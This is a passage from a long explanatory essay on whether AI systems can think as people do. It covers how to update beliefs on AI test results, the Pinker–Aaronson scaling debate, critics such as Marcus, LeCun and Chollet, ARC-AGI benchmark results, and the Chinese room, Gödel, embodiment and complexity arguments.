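The physical argument rules out prior odds of zero for machine intelligence. Someone who starts at zero will stay there whatever the evidence, because zero multiplied by any likelihood ratio is still zero. The argument does not establish how far above zero to start for a particular system, or how likely that system would be to pass a given test without being able to think, so readers need another basis for those figures.

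Deutsch has named a result that would change his mind. SlashGear's *OpenAI CEO Questions Whether This Is The Ultimate Test For True AGI* describes a September 2025 conversation in which Sam Altman suggested that language models might solve quantum gravity within a few years. Altman asked about a future GPT-8 that did so and could explain why it had picked the problem and how it had solved it. According to The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story*, Deutsch agreed that this would be convincing evidence. Anthropic's models solved two open problems in black hole physics in 2026, but this falls short of Deutsch's standard because he also wants to know why the system cared about the problem.

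People can also argue in the other direction, from AI results to the theory. Colombo (2026), in *Computational Theory of Mind*, counts the success of artificial systems at learning, reasoning and language among the evidence that the mind is a computing system. Such successes show that computation is enough for tasks that many people thought needed something more. They are weaker evidence about how people perform those tasks, because a machine may do the same task differently, as aeroplanes fly without flapping their wings. A reader who treats a high score as real reasoning only because they already believe that reasoning is computation cannot then cite that reasoning as new support for the belief.

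### Why a failure can look like one more gap

People who see the mind as a biological computer usually see it as a flawed one. The brain evolved for survival and has many faults. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two equal lines with different arrowheads look unequal even to someone who has just measured them. Most people can repeat only about seven digits after hearing them once. Many people who are told that a woman was a student activist judge it more likely that she is a feminist bank teller than that she is a bank teller. This can't be right, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

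Nobody concludes from these human errors that people do not think. A reader who keeps them in mind will tend to see an AI system's mistakes as gaps of the same general kind, even when no person would make them. Rapaport takes this view of two common complaints about neural networks, that nobody can see how they reach their decisions and that they absorb biases from their training data. People often have the same limitations, so he does not think either has to prevent AI from succeeding.

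This attitude has a drawback that its supporters sometimes miss. Suppose readers C and D both give even odds that a model can reason, and test it with the word problem about the smaller kiwis. Both think a model that cannot reason would fail with probability 0.6. C believes good reasoners often slip and puts their chance of failing at 0.3, while D puts it at 0.02.

| | Belief after a failure | Belief after a pass |
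|---|---|---|
| C (reasoners often slip) | 33% | 64% |
| D (reasoners almost never slip) | 3% | 71% |

A failure barely changes C's view, but it almost settles the question for D. C must also learn less from a pass, because a reader who excuses failures as slips cannot then treat each success as if slips were rare.

Readers also risk explaining every failure as "one more gap". They can avoid this by saying what would count as a gap. Human slips often disappear when the person has more time, a pencil or a hint. If a model's errors also disappear when it can write out its working or when someone points to the irrelevant detail, a temporary lapse is a good explanation. If it keeps making the same mistake despite every kind of help, it probably lacks the ability, at least for problems of that type.

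On this view, AI failures should be scattered and mostly repairable, with no single boundary that machines cannot cross. Passing a test should count as showing a real ability unless there is evidence of a shortcut, because being a machine does not rule the ability out. The view also gives no reason to expect progress to stop at the human level. It does not imply that *scaling*, training larger models on more data with more computing power, will be enough to reach that level. That depends on what program the brain runs and whether training can find something as good.

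### What Pinker and Aaronson expected in 2022

An exchange from June 2022 shows how far two people can disagree about scaling even if both think of the mind as a computer. *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!* (Aaronson, 2022) contains an essay by the Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker and a reply by Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who was about to spend a year at OpenAI working on AI safety. The best-known language model at the time was GPT-3, which OpenAI had released in 2020.

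Pinker defined intelligence as the ability to use information to attain a goal in an environment, and said that using information meant performing computations. He therefore had no objection in principle to intelligent machines, but he did object to the idea of "general intelligence", which he thought people treated as a kind of magic substance. He thought there were as many intelligences as goals and environments, so he expected "better and better gadgets", each good at its own job.

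Aaronson replied with a thought experiment based on the physical argument. He imagined a computer that simulates Einstein's brain neuron by neuron and runs a thousand times faster. Given what Einstein knew in 1904, it would discover special relativity within hours. With similar copies of other great scientists and writers, these machines would soon do most of the world's important thinking. Aaronson wanted an example that would clearly count as superintelligence, so that whether it could be built became an engineering question. He did not expect anyone to build AI this way.

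Pinker answered that current AI was not heading towards a simulated Einstein, and that Einstein himself had not been brilliant in many areas, including world politics. He added that speed would help less than Aaronson supposed, because there are so many possible theories that searching them a thousand times faster would make little difference. Scientists would also still have to wait for experiments. Aaronson accepted that experiments take time but thought the point about search did not apply, because the simulated Einstein would already have Einstein's talent for finding the right theories before it was sped up.

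In a second round of their debate that July, which Aaronson published in *More AI debate between me and Steven Pinker!*, Pinker compared superintelligence to Superman's powers, which anyone can imagine but no single physiology could provide. Aaronson imagined a nineteenth-century sceptic who doubts that one machine could ever play music, manage finances and send messages across the world. The sceptic would be right that each task was hard, but a general-purpose computer can do all of them.

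As of late 2026, several of Pinker's expectations about engineering look wrong. He wrote that nobody was using GPT-3 to answer email or write articles or legal briefs, except as a demonstration, and he blamed the model's lack of any way to represent intentions. OpenAI released ChatGPT a few months later, and people now use language models for all three. He also doubted that larger models would avoid the blunders that the critics Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis had found in smaller ones. Leading models have since scored above 90% on many older tests, although some still make mistakes on altered word problems and similar trick questions.

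The idea that the mind is a set of separate gadgets has not held up well either. A single model now answers most questions on Humanity's Last Exam and also writes software. Its abilities are uneven, as Pinker would expect, but nobody built it separately for each subject on the exam.

These results are a poor test of scaling alone because developers have also trained models to work through problems step by step and given them tools for searching the web and running code. Pinker had contrasted scaling with adding new mechanisms, such as a knowledge database, and some of these changes arguably count as new mechanisms. Part of the progress may therefore support his view of what was missing.

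Other predictions were too vague to score. Pinker wrote that machines appeared to be "years if not decades" from surpassing people at driving, which would fit almost any outcome. His claim that speeding up scientists a thousandfold would not speed up science a thousandfold remains plausible, and nothing since has contradicted it.

Aaronson made fewer firm predictions. He expected that by 2030 people would know far more about whether scaled-up models could represent the world, reject absurd premises or produce original proofs and scientific hypotheses. The question about proofs was answered early, since AI systems have now proved conjectures that had been open for decades. His earlier record was worse. In a comment quoted in *No one had predicted GPT-3. How do you update your priors?* (2022), he admitted that he had "utterly failed to predict the deep learning revolution" and had once thought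 it stupid to expect human-level AI to emerge from more computing power. Pinker also admitted that GPT-3 and similar networks had refuted his intuitions about what they could do.

The argument resumed in autumn 2026, when Pinker exchanged open letters with the blogger Scott Alexander, who had sided with Aaronson in 2022. This time it was mainly about the dangers of AI. In *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026), Pinker accepted that AI has real dangers but warned that predictions of doom may be counterproductive. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* (2026), Alexander called Pinker's public writing on the subject dishonourable.

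The success of later models is much weaker evidence against Pinker's other claim from 2022, that people do not learn or use language the way GPT-3 does. A model could match adults on every language test and still have learned in a completely different way. Pinker pointed out that GPT-3 needed about half a trillion words of training text, or about 10,000 years of continuous speech, while children speak fairly well after three years. Children also need other people around them, since hearing children of deaf parents do not pick up spoken language from radio and television.

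## The view that AI still lacks important parts of human thinking

In what might be called the middle view, thinking is a kind of computation, but today's AI lacks some of its parts. Nobody fully understands how people think, so some of the missing parts may not have names yet.

Many of the best-known critics of large language models hold this view. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus expects AGI to combine deep learning (training neural networks with many layers) with something else. Yann LeCun thinks the first AGI may come from deep learning but not from language models, according to Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026). The AI researcher François Chollet wants systems that use neural networks for quick pattern recognition and symbolic reasoning for structured problems, The Decoder reports. All three propose ways to build a thinking machine, which would make little sense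 if they believed, as readers often assume, that machines cannot think at all.

A reader who holds this view learns little from a high score unless the task required the part of human thinking they believe AI lacks.

### Symbols and world models

Someone who learns a game of repeating whatever the other player says can repeat a word they have never heard before. Marcus has long argued that neural networks often fail to learn rules like this in a way that applies to every input. They do well on inputs that resemble their training examples and become unreliable on others. He thinks a system needs *variables*, placeholders like the x in algebra that can stand for anything, and operations that work whatever the variable contains. He would expect failures like the one on the word problem about the smaller kiwis, since a system that had the rule for adding up fruit would count the kiwis regardless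 of their size.

LeCun thinks the missing part is a *world model*, an internal model that predicts what will happen next and how one's own actions would change it. JEPA, his alternative to language models, learns from images and video by predicting an abstract summary of a hidden part of the scene. The summary leaves out details such as the exact position of every leaf.

He also argues that language models' mistakes build up. If a model gets each step right with probability *p* and cannot recover from an error, it completes *n* steps with probability *pⁿ*. With 99% reliability per step, it would complete a 100-step task only 37% of the time.

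In *Cognitive Dark Matter*, Mineault, Griffiths and Escola (2026) checked this pattern against data from METR, an organisation that tests how long a task AI models can complete. If the risk of failure stayed constant throughout a task, the tasks a model completes 80% of the time would be about a third as long as those it completes half the time. GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 fit that figure. From GPT-4 onwards, the ratio of the two lengths has been about 0.2, so models do somewhat better on long tasks than they would if the risk were constant. For people the ratio is about 0.04, so their success rate falls much more slowly as tasks get longer.

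LeCun's arithmetic is correct, but progress has continued because developers have kept lowering the risk of error at each step. At 99.9% reliability per step, the 100-step task succeeds 90% of the time. The length of task that the best model completes half the time rose from 4 minutes with GPT-4 to 16 hours with Anthropic's Mythos.

Mineault and colleagues think the remaining difference in the ratio shows that models are worse than people at noticing and correcting their own mistakes. The difference does not show that people do better on the tasks. In the data the researchers use, people completed about half of the 90-minute tasks and a fifth of the 16-hour ones, while Mythos completed half of the 16-hour ones.

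### Learning from few examples

Pinker's observation that children learn to speak from far less language than GPT-3 needed has become one of the main arguments that AI lacks something. The argument is about *sample efficiency*, which is how well a system learns from a given number of examples. In *The data black hole at the center of AI* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel estimates that a person takes in about 200 million tokens (words or pieces of words) by adulthood. Developers train leading models on tens to hundreds of trillions. Ten trillion tokens is 50,000 times the human total, and 200 trillion is a million times.

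Patel finds a similar gap in driving. A teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours. Waymo and Tesla have needed at least a thousand times as much data, even if one counts the teenager's sixteen years of earlier physical experience.

He concludes that models have improved mainly because developers gave them more and better data, and that models learn little more from each example than they used to. To add a skill, companies pay hundreds of experts to write examples and marking schemes. In training, a model may attempt one problem hundreds or thousands of times, while a student would try it once or twice.

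Some people object that evolution did most of human learning in advance. Patel replies that the human genome holds about three gigabytes, while a leading model takes up terabytes, so the genome is too small to hold what a trained brain contains. He thinks evolution instead gave people a good way of learning, which he thinks AI lacks.

People also learn from what they see and touch, and counting this would raise their total to tens or hundreds of billions of tokens. But blind and deaf people have the same general intelligence as everyone else, even though they miss much of this information.

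Larger models learn more from the same data, so perhaps models only need to grow. Patel answers with the "Chinchilla" scaling law, a formula that researchers at DeepMind fitted to the results of many training runs:

loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

The loss measures how badly a model predicts text, N is the number of adjustable values in the model, D is the amount of training data, and the other letters are constants. An infinitely large model would make the middle term zero but leave the last term unchanged. It could reach the same loss as a model with the best balance of size and data for its computing budget, using about a tenth of the data. That tenfold reduction is small compared with a gap of 50,000 or more.

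However, the formula is about predicting text, which people do much worse than language models. It does not show how many examples a trained model needs to learn something new. People who already speak three languages often learn a fourth more quickly, and a model might also learn quickly after very inefficient initial training. Patel doubts this because developers still need so much expert data to add a skill to a trained model. But his figures do not measure how well a model learns within a session, from what it reads and tries, without any change to its adjustable values.

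Patel thinks AI can be useful despite its poor sample efficiency. A company can train a model once and use it in billions of sessions, so even very wasteful training can be profitable. He expects AI to struggle more in jobs that regularly involve problems nobody could train it for in advance, and he would bet that demand for human software engineers will be higher in 2028 than in 2026.

### Theories that go beyond the data

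Felin and Holweg, in *Theory Is All You Need*, argue that language models predict from past data, while people form theories about causes and act to test them. Their main example is heavier-than-air flight. Before the first such flight, the record consisted largely of failures, and a forecaster relying only on that record would have expected more of them. The people who succeeded believed flight was possible before the data supported it, and that belief led them to run experiments that produced new data. Felin and Holweg call this mismatch a *data-belief asymmetry* and think human discovery depends on it.

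They only partly belong to the middle view, because they also reject the comparison between minds and computers. But a reader could accept their account of discovery and still think a program could form and test theories.

Felin and Holweg describe AI as "largely backward-looking and imitative". AI's proofs of open conjectures make this claim harder to defend but don't fully answer it, because mathematicians had already stated the conjectures and a computer can check the answer. Their harder case is a person who picks an unpopular idea and works out which experiment would show that it is right.

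### Cognitive dark matter

Mineault and colleagues offer a general explanation of why AI would lack some human abilities. They use the term *cognitive dark matter* for brain functions that shape behaviour but are hard to infer from behaviour alone. While writing a good essay, someone may abandon two weaker plans, notice that they are getting tired and guess which passage would bore the reader. None of this appears in the essay, so a model that learns to produce similar essays gets no direct information about it. The model may produce similar text by a different process that fails in other situations.

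In Mineault and colleagues' more formal version of the argument, brain activity (X) causes both the text people write (Y) and other behaviour, such as eye movements (Z). Developers train models to reproduce Y, but many different versions of X could have produced the same Y, so training on Y alone leaves X uncertain. Mineault and colleagues name six areas where they think this matters most: monitoring one's own thinking, switching strategy, learning throughout life, inventing new explanations, social and common-sense reasoning, and emotional intelligence.

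The main illustration from Mineault and colleagues is a small experiment. They asked three leading models of late 2025, ten times each, to build a web page for practising chess positions in which one move gives checkmate. The models wrote competent code for the board but often included impossible positions. When given repeated feedback, Claude Code kept the same failing strategy, although it could have checked the positions with a chess library it had already loaded. A person who could write that code would probably have checked. Mineault and colleagues expected that later models might fix this fault, and their example is weak evidence about the models of late 2026.

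They call for three kinds of measurement:

- **Large behavioural studies.** Researchers would fit models of human thinking to people's choices in complex tasks, then use the hidden quantities in those models to train AI.
- **Traces of the process.** These include eye movements, mouse movements and recordings of people thinking aloud as they work.
- **Brain recordings paired with behaviour.** These would measure X directly. Existing large datasets of this kind mostly cover vision and language, which AI already handles well.

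Mineault and colleagues suggest about 500 hours of recordings as a first milestone, so that researchers can test whether such training helps before they collect much more. Whether models lack these abilities now is a separate question from whether they need recordings of people to acquire them. Mineault and colleagues accept that ordinary AI research may solve the problem first.

### ARC-AGI as a test of a missing ability

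Chollet designed the ARC-AGI puzzles to isolate an ability he thought AI lacked. In 2019 he defined intelligence as *skill-acquisition efficiency*, meaning how efficiently a system turns its prior knowledge and experience into skill at new tasks. Under this definition, a program that beats everyone at chess isn't necessarily intelligent, because its makers may have given it that skill through built-in knowledge or millions of practice games. A fair comparison between two learners must account for what each knew at the start and how much each practiced.

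Each puzzle in ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 shows a few pairs of coloured grids. One unstated rule, such as "fill every closed shape with yellow", turns the first grid of every pair into the second. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Every puzzle has a different rule, so the answer to one does not give the answer to another.

Two people who tried the private ARC-AGI-1 puzzles scored 97% and 98%, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). For ARC-AGI-2, between two and ten members of the public attempted each puzzle, and at least two people solved every one. People can therefore solve all of these puzzles without training, but a typical person would not necessarily score 100%.

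In a statement that Willison (2024) quotes, Chollet noted that scores on ARC-AGI-1 had taken four years to rise from 0% with GPT-3 to 5% with GPT-4o. OpenAI's o3 then scored 75.7% in December 2024, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computing. Chollet wrote that "all intuition about AI capabilities" would need updating. He still maintained in *Benchmarking Agentic Intelligence* (2025) that large-scale pretraining "has plateaued on true generalization". He credited the progress to methods that let a system adapt while it works on a problem, which larger models alone did not have.

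Scores on ARC-AGI-2 also rose sharply. When ARC Prize, the foundation behind the tests, published the results of its 2025 contest, the best commercial model it had verified scored 37.6%. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winner of the 2026 contest reached 91.25% on private puzzles.

Some contest entries help show what filled the gap. Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* presents a program with no neural network that solved 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles for a tiny fraction of a cent each. The program and a neural network did better together than either did alone, which supports Marcus and Chollet's preference for mixed systems. Frieder's *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (2026) describes a system that scored 87.22% on the public leaderboard. It also mixes the two approaches,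 using an openly available language model to write and test small programs that transform the grids. But Frieder found that its performance came from many design and training choices, with no single decisive component.

These results weaken one part of the case for recording human thought. Mineault and colleagues had found that only two of the 37 benchmarks in developers' launch reports tested an ability from their list. One was ARC-AGI-2, which tested switching strategy, and they wrote that models struggled with it. Frieder's system did well on it without the data they call for.

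Vakde's *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* gives a reason to doubt that neural networks always need vast amounts of data. Vakde trained a small network from scratch on about a thousand puzzles, and it scored 44% on ARC-AGI-1. It scored only 7% on ARC-AGI-2, so it is still far from human performance.

### The rise on ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3, which ARC Prize launched in March 2026, consists of simple turn-based games with no instructions. Players have to explore, work out the rules and the goal, and plan how to reach it. Buntz (2026) reports in *R&D World* that ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public and found that people could solve every game, while every leading AI model scored under 1%. The score depends on how many actions a player uses as well as how many levels they finish, so a model could complete a level and still earn little for it.

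Scores then rose within months, by amounts that depended heavily on the software around the model, known as a *harness*:

| Model | Date in 2026 | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading models at launch | March | under 1% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

GPT-6.2 Astra was the first model to reach 100% on ARC-AGI-3, according to TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026). The standard setup gives every company's model the same simple interface and carries forward only the notes the model writes. The adapted setup also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one action to the next and condenses earlier material when a session gets long.

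OpenAI argued in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that the standard setup understated what its models could do. In one game, no leading model had got past the first level on the official leaderboard, but GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels once it could keep its reasoning. According to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that shared conditions make comparisons between companies fair. After GPT-6 Astra appeared, The Next Web took the sceptical side in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*.

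The harness does not explain the whole rise, because leading models' scores on the standard setup still rose from under 1% to 70.3% in eight months. The adapted setup lets the model remember its own thinking, as the human players could, so it is arguably the fairer comparison with people. It still does not tell the model the rules of a game. The standard setup is better for comparing models with each other. It also tests whether a model records what it will need later, and the gap of about thirty points between the two setups suggests that even GPT-6.2 Astra often does not. Someone who thinks AI lacks the ability to monitor its own thinking can reasonably point to that gap.

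The scores under different settings support this explanation. In ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the model scored at least 96.7% with the adapted setup at every reasoning level tested. With the standard setup, its score ranged from 17.5% at low reasoning effort to 62.7% at the maximum, apparently because extra reasoning made up for some of the lost memory.

ARC Prize wrongly predicted before the launch that AI would need many more actions than people even when it solved a game. On 96% of levels in the adapted setup, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median person who completed the level, and on average it used about half as many. That median excludes people who gave up, which makes the result more impressive.

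An optimist can therefore say that a model now learns new games more efficiently than people do, which is close to what Chollet wanted to measure. A sceptic can answer that the comparison counts only actions within the game. Chollet's definition also takes prior experience into account, and a model has already been trained on thousands of lifetimes of text and possibly on many similar games. Chollet complained that AI companies had prepared for ARC-AGI-2 by "trying to guess in advance every possible task" and expected them to do the same with ARC-AGI-3, according to a Fast Company interview quoted in the forum thread *Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) News and Discussions*.

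How much the rise should change a sceptic's mind depends on how likely they thought such preparation was to succeed. Suppose a sceptic starts with a 10% belief that a model can learn new tasks as people do. They think a model with this ability has an 80% chance of passing, and a model without it has a 5% chance. A pass then raises their belief to 64%. If they instead think practice on similar games gives a model without the ability a 40% chance, a pass raises their belief to only 18%. The 40% estimate is reasonable, but a sceptic who uses it cannot also treat the low scores in March as strong evidence that the ability was missing, because under that estimate a failure lowers their belief only from 10% to about 4%.

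A reader may accept that AI has acquired the ability but doubt how far it extends. ARC Prize notes that the games, unlike most of life, have fixed rules and definite goals, and it does not regard GPT-6 Astra as AGI.

### Whether sceptics rename the missing part after each success

Some people accuse the sceptics of naming a new missing ability every time AI acquires the last one. ARC-AGI is now on its third version, and ARC Prize is considering a successor that would test open-ended innovation. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* accuses Marcus of helping to write one definition of AGI and then shifting the debate to ten harder requirements, some of which sound more like superintelligence.

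The charge resembles the *AI effect*, the tendency to stop counting an ability as intelligence once machines have it. But critics can also honestly shorten their list of missing parts as AI improves. If a car lacks wheels, an engine and a steering wheel, fitting the wheels is real progress, but the car still won't go. A critic is consistent if they named the remaining parts beforehand and now accept that AI has gained the new one.

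ARC Prize does fairly well by this standard. When it launched ARC-AGI-3, it said that a perfect score would not prove AGI, and it reported that its own prediction about efficiency had failed. Marcus's ten requirements come from his bet with the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage at the end of 2024, so he did not invent them in response to GPT-6 Astra. Forrester's complaint about their difficulty is stronger, because if most people could not meet a requirement either, an AI's failure does not show that it lacks a part of ordinary human thinking.

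While playing ARC-AGI-3, GPT-6 Astra wrote itself notes in a compact, code-like shorthand that recorded where objects were, how they worked and what to do next. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) calls it "extraordinarily vindicating" that an OpenAI product builds symbolic models of the world. The notes support his claim that intelligent systems need symbols. They give much less support to the idea that engineers have to build the symbolic machinery in, because the model devised the shorthand as it played. Marcus acknowledges that outsiders know little about how the system works, and he says the key open question is how robust the new ability is.

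The charge does have force against anyone who adds new items to the list as quickly as AI removes the old ones. Someone who has named several barriers that AI soon overcame should trust their own judgement less about the next one, even if the argument for it sounds good.

### Why a missing part might not mean a long delay

In a 2026 post on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander disputes the inference some people make that AGI must be far away if language models cannot become AGI. He grants for the sake of argument that AGI needs a new paradigm, but argues that it would probably still use neural networks, since the brain is one. The change might then be about as big as the invention of the transformer (the design behind language models) in 2017 or of modern deep learning around 2010.

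Alexander estimates the wait with *Lindy's law*, the rule of thumb that something will probably last about as long again as it already has. In one common version, if *T* years have passed since the last advance of a given size, the chance of another within *t* years is *t*/(*T* + *t*). The transformer is nine years old, so the chance of a comparable advance is 25% within three years and 50% within nine. For an advance as big as deep learning, which came sixteen years ago, the chance reaches 25% after about five years. People who think language models alone will lead to AGI expect it at roughly the same dates.

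He thinks the wait could be shorter, because the number of AI researchers has grown quickly and companies already have the computing power to scale up a new idea. If progress with language models stalled, companies would also start trying the many alternatives researchers have already proposed.

The estimate depends heavily on which past advance one picks. If the missing part is as fundamental as the invention of neural networks in the 1950s, the same formula does not reach a 25% chance for more than twenty years. The next major advance might also supply something other than the missing part, so a 25% chance of a new paradigm does not mean a 25% chance of AGI. Alexander's argument supports the claim that needing a new paradigm does not imply a long wait better than it supports any particular estimate of the wait.

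A new paradigm could even make progress more abrupt. In *Foom & Doom 1*, the researcher Steven Byrnes treats the human brain as proof that a much better approach than language models exists, and he expects that approach to need very little computing power for training. Patel's figures on sample efficiency also suggest that progress could be abrupt, because a machine that learned as efficiently as a person could do far more with the data and computers AI companies already have.

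## The view that no computer program can think as people do

Critics such as Marcus and LeCun expect a better design to supply what today's AI lacks, but others think no program could ever supply it. Their best-known arguments are John Searle's Chinese room, an argument from Gödel's theorem, the claim that thinking depends on having a body, and a newer claim that minds are too complex for mathematics to model. These arguments have very different consequences for AI results, though people often cite them together. Searle could be right even if a machine passed every test, whereas if minds are too complex to model, there should be some tests that machines never pass.

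### Searle's Chinese room

In the 1970s, Roger Schank's group at Yale wrote programs that answered questions about simple stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burned to a crisp, and he storms out without paying. A reader can tell that he did not eat it, although this isn't in the story, and Schank's programs could also answer questions about things left unstated. Some researchers concluded that the programs literally understood the stories. Searle (1980), in *Minds, brains, and programs*, tried to show that they did not.

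Searle imagines himself alone in a room with batches of Chinese writing, which he cannot read, and a set of rules in English. The rules tell him which Chinese symbols to hand out when other symbols come in, and he recognises the symbols only by their shapes. To the people outside, the incoming symbols are questions and his replies are answers as good as a native speaker's, but Searle still understands no Chinese. He is doing everything a computer would do with the same program, so he concludes that running the program would not make a computer understand Chinese either.

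The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* also gives his broader argument, which has three premises:

1. A program handles symbols only by their form.
2. Minds have thoughts that mean something.
3. Handling symbols by their form is never enough to give them meaning.

It follows that running a program is never enough to produce a mind. An example from *Why Minds Are Not Like Computers* (Schulman, 2009) helps show why someone might accept the premise about meaning. A person who follows a long list of instructions such as "decide if these two numbers are equal" may work out that they are sorting something but still be unable to tell whether it is books, names or addresses, because the steps would be the same.

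The most common objection is that Searle is only one part of a larger system, which includes the rules and the paper, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle replies that he could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head. He would then be the whole system, and he still would not understand Chinese.

The philosopher David Cole has a better reply. Suppose the people outside ask in Chinese, "How tall are you?" or "What did you have for breakfast?" The answers will not describe Searle, because his memories and beliefs play no part in producing them. So if the program creates any understanding, it belongs to a different mind from Searle's, and his failure to understand Chinese does not show that this other mind is missing. Cole's reply means that the story of the room cannot establish the premise about meaning by itself, though it does not prove that the other mind exists.

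The philosophers Paul and Patricia Churchland add that intuition may be a poor guide to whether a program can think. They imagine someone who waves a magnet in a dark room, sees no light and decides that light cannot be electromagnetic. Light is electromagnetic, but nobody can wave a magnet fast enough to make it visible. Picturing a man shuffling paper may likewise mislead us about what a vast and very fast computation can do.

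Searle regarded the brain as a machine and wrote that "only a machine could think". In his view, an artificial device could also think if it had the same causal powers as a brain, but running the right program would not give it those powers.

No test score can count against this argument, because Searle assumed from the start that the answers would be perfect. Nonzero's *Yes, AIs ‘understand’ things* claims that large language models fatally undermine the Chinese room, but their success shows only that a program can hold a conversation, which Searle had already granted. Evidence about brains could matter more, since he treated it as an empirical fact that the brain's causal features produce understanding. If neuroscientists found that those features do so only because of the computation they carry out, his position would be seriously weakened.

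### The argument from Gödel's theorem

In 1961, the philosopher J. R. Lucas argued that a theorem by Kurt Gödel shows that minds are not machines. The theorem is about *formal systems*, which consist of fixed axioms and rules for deriving further statements. A system is consistent if nobody can derive a contradiction in it. Gödel showed that every consistent system F that can handle simple arithmetic has a sentence G that amounts to "F cannot prove G". F cannot prove G, so G is true.

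*Foundations of Artificial Intelligence Frameworks* (2025) quotes Lucas's conclusion that he could perceive something beyond the system's powers and therefore could not be that system. His reasoning has three premises:

1. If a person's mind is a machine, some formal system F contains all the arithmetic that this person can prove.
2. F is consistent, so it cannot prove its own sentence G.
3. The person can see that G is true.

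If all three are true, the person can do something F cannot, and the same argument works against any other proposed system. Roger Penrose later used Gödel's theorem to argue that computation cannot account for consciousness.

The argument's weak point is its claim that the person can see that G is true. Gödel's theorem shows only that if F is consistent, then G is true, and F can prove this conditional statement too. To go further, Lucas would have to know that the system describing his own mathematical thinking is consistent. Nobody has written such a system down, let alone checked it. Even great logicians have accepted inconsistent assumptions, as Gottlob Frege did in his work on the foundations of arithmetic until Bertrand Russell wrote to him in 1902 to point out a contradiction. People have good reasons to trust simpler systems, such as ordinary arithmetic, but a machine working in a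 stronger system can use the same reasons.

AI's proofs of famous conjectures do not refute Lucas. A computer-checked proof is a proof in a formal system, which is what he thought machines could produce. The sentence he thought a machine could not prove is different for each machine, and it is not an ordinary open problem. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis with AI in November 2026 therefore did not affect his argument, and a machine's failure to prove some other conjecture would not support it.

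A language model could write that its own Gödel sentence is true. It would not have proved this, but Lucas has not proved his either. Gödel's theorem limits what a consistent system can prove, not what a fallible program or person can assert without proof.

The proofs count against a looser idea that people sometimes take from Penrose, that finding a difficult proof requires insight that no computation can supply. Anyone who expected machines to fail at famous conjectures for this reason should now be less confident in that idea.

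### Dreyfus and the importance of the body

Hubert Dreyfus criticised AI in a 1965 report, *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, and in his 1972 book *What Computers Can't Do*. He thought people understand things by drawing on background skills and intuitions they seldom put into words. For example, most adults know how close to stand to a stranger, but few could give a rule that works at a party, in a lift and at a funeral.

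His argument also needs three premises:

1. Human understanding depends on this unspoken background.
2. Nobody can turn the background into a complete set of explicit rules.
3. A program has only explicit rules to work with.

The claim about programs described AI well in 1965. It fits neural networks much less well, because their developers write a training procedure, not the rules the network ends up using. A network can learn to recognise faces even though nobody has ever stated how to do it. The philosopher Andy Clark accepts that programs like Schank's understood nothing about restaurants, but thinks we can infer little from this about systems that work more like a brain.

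More recent supporters of *embodiment* emphasize the body itself. Most people know what a hamburger is because they have seen, held or eaten one. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad argues that symbols need a connection to the world through the senses and movement, which a system that has only processed text would lack.

Many philosophers who accept that the man in Searle's room understands no Chinese reply that a computer in a robot with cameras and hands could learn what words mean. If they are right, thinking requires a body, but a program can still think if it has one. This kind of embodiment argument therefore belongs with the view that AI lacks important parts.

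Ruling out every program requires another claim. Searle adds that a camera would only send the computer more symbols. If a ticker tape brought the digits from a video camera into his room, he would have more work but would still not learn any Chinese. Others might insist that the body must be alive, but they would need to explain what a living body contributes that an artificial one could not.

AI results can test an embodiment argument if its supporters say which tasks require a body. Dreyfus's premises suggest that programs should do badly wherever people rely on unspoken background knowledge, as they do in everyday conversation. The fluency of language models is evidence against that. A supporter might instead predict particular mistakes that researchers could look for, such as errors about which objects fit inside others. But someone who says that a model's words are empty however well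 it uses them has, like Searle, no prediction to test.

### Landgrebe and Smith's argument from complexity

Jobst Landgrebe, who founded an AI company, and Barry Smith, a philosopher at the University at Buffalo, published *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* in 2022. A review by Saba (2022), in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, calls their case perhaps the strongest ever made against human-level AI. Its main premises are:

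1. To build a machine with human-level intelligence, engineers would need an adequate mathematical model of the system that produces human intelligence.
2. That system is a *complex system*.
3. Nobody can ever have an adequate mathematical model of a complex system.

In *Why machines do not understand*, Landgrebe and Smith (2023) conclude that AGI is impossible because the human mind is a complex system. Such a system's parts and boundaries change, energy keeps flowing through it, its behaviour depends on its surroundings, and small differences can grow into large ones. The weather is another example. Forecasters have useful models of it, but Landgrebe and Smith call such models "partial emulations" and think that computers can never do more than partially emulate the human mind.

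Landgrebe and Smith (2026) insist in *Why machines will still not rule the world* that they are materialists. They call their position "nomological monism", describe it as a strict version of materialism, and do not believe that the brain contains a soul. They argue that nobody can get the equations needed to compute the brain's behaviour, or measure the starting state of the roughly 10²⁶ particles involved. They do not claim that the behaviour would be uncomputable if someone had the right equations, so they think that Deutsch's argument from physics, even if sound, does not affect theirs.

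### The gamble and what it implies for machine learning

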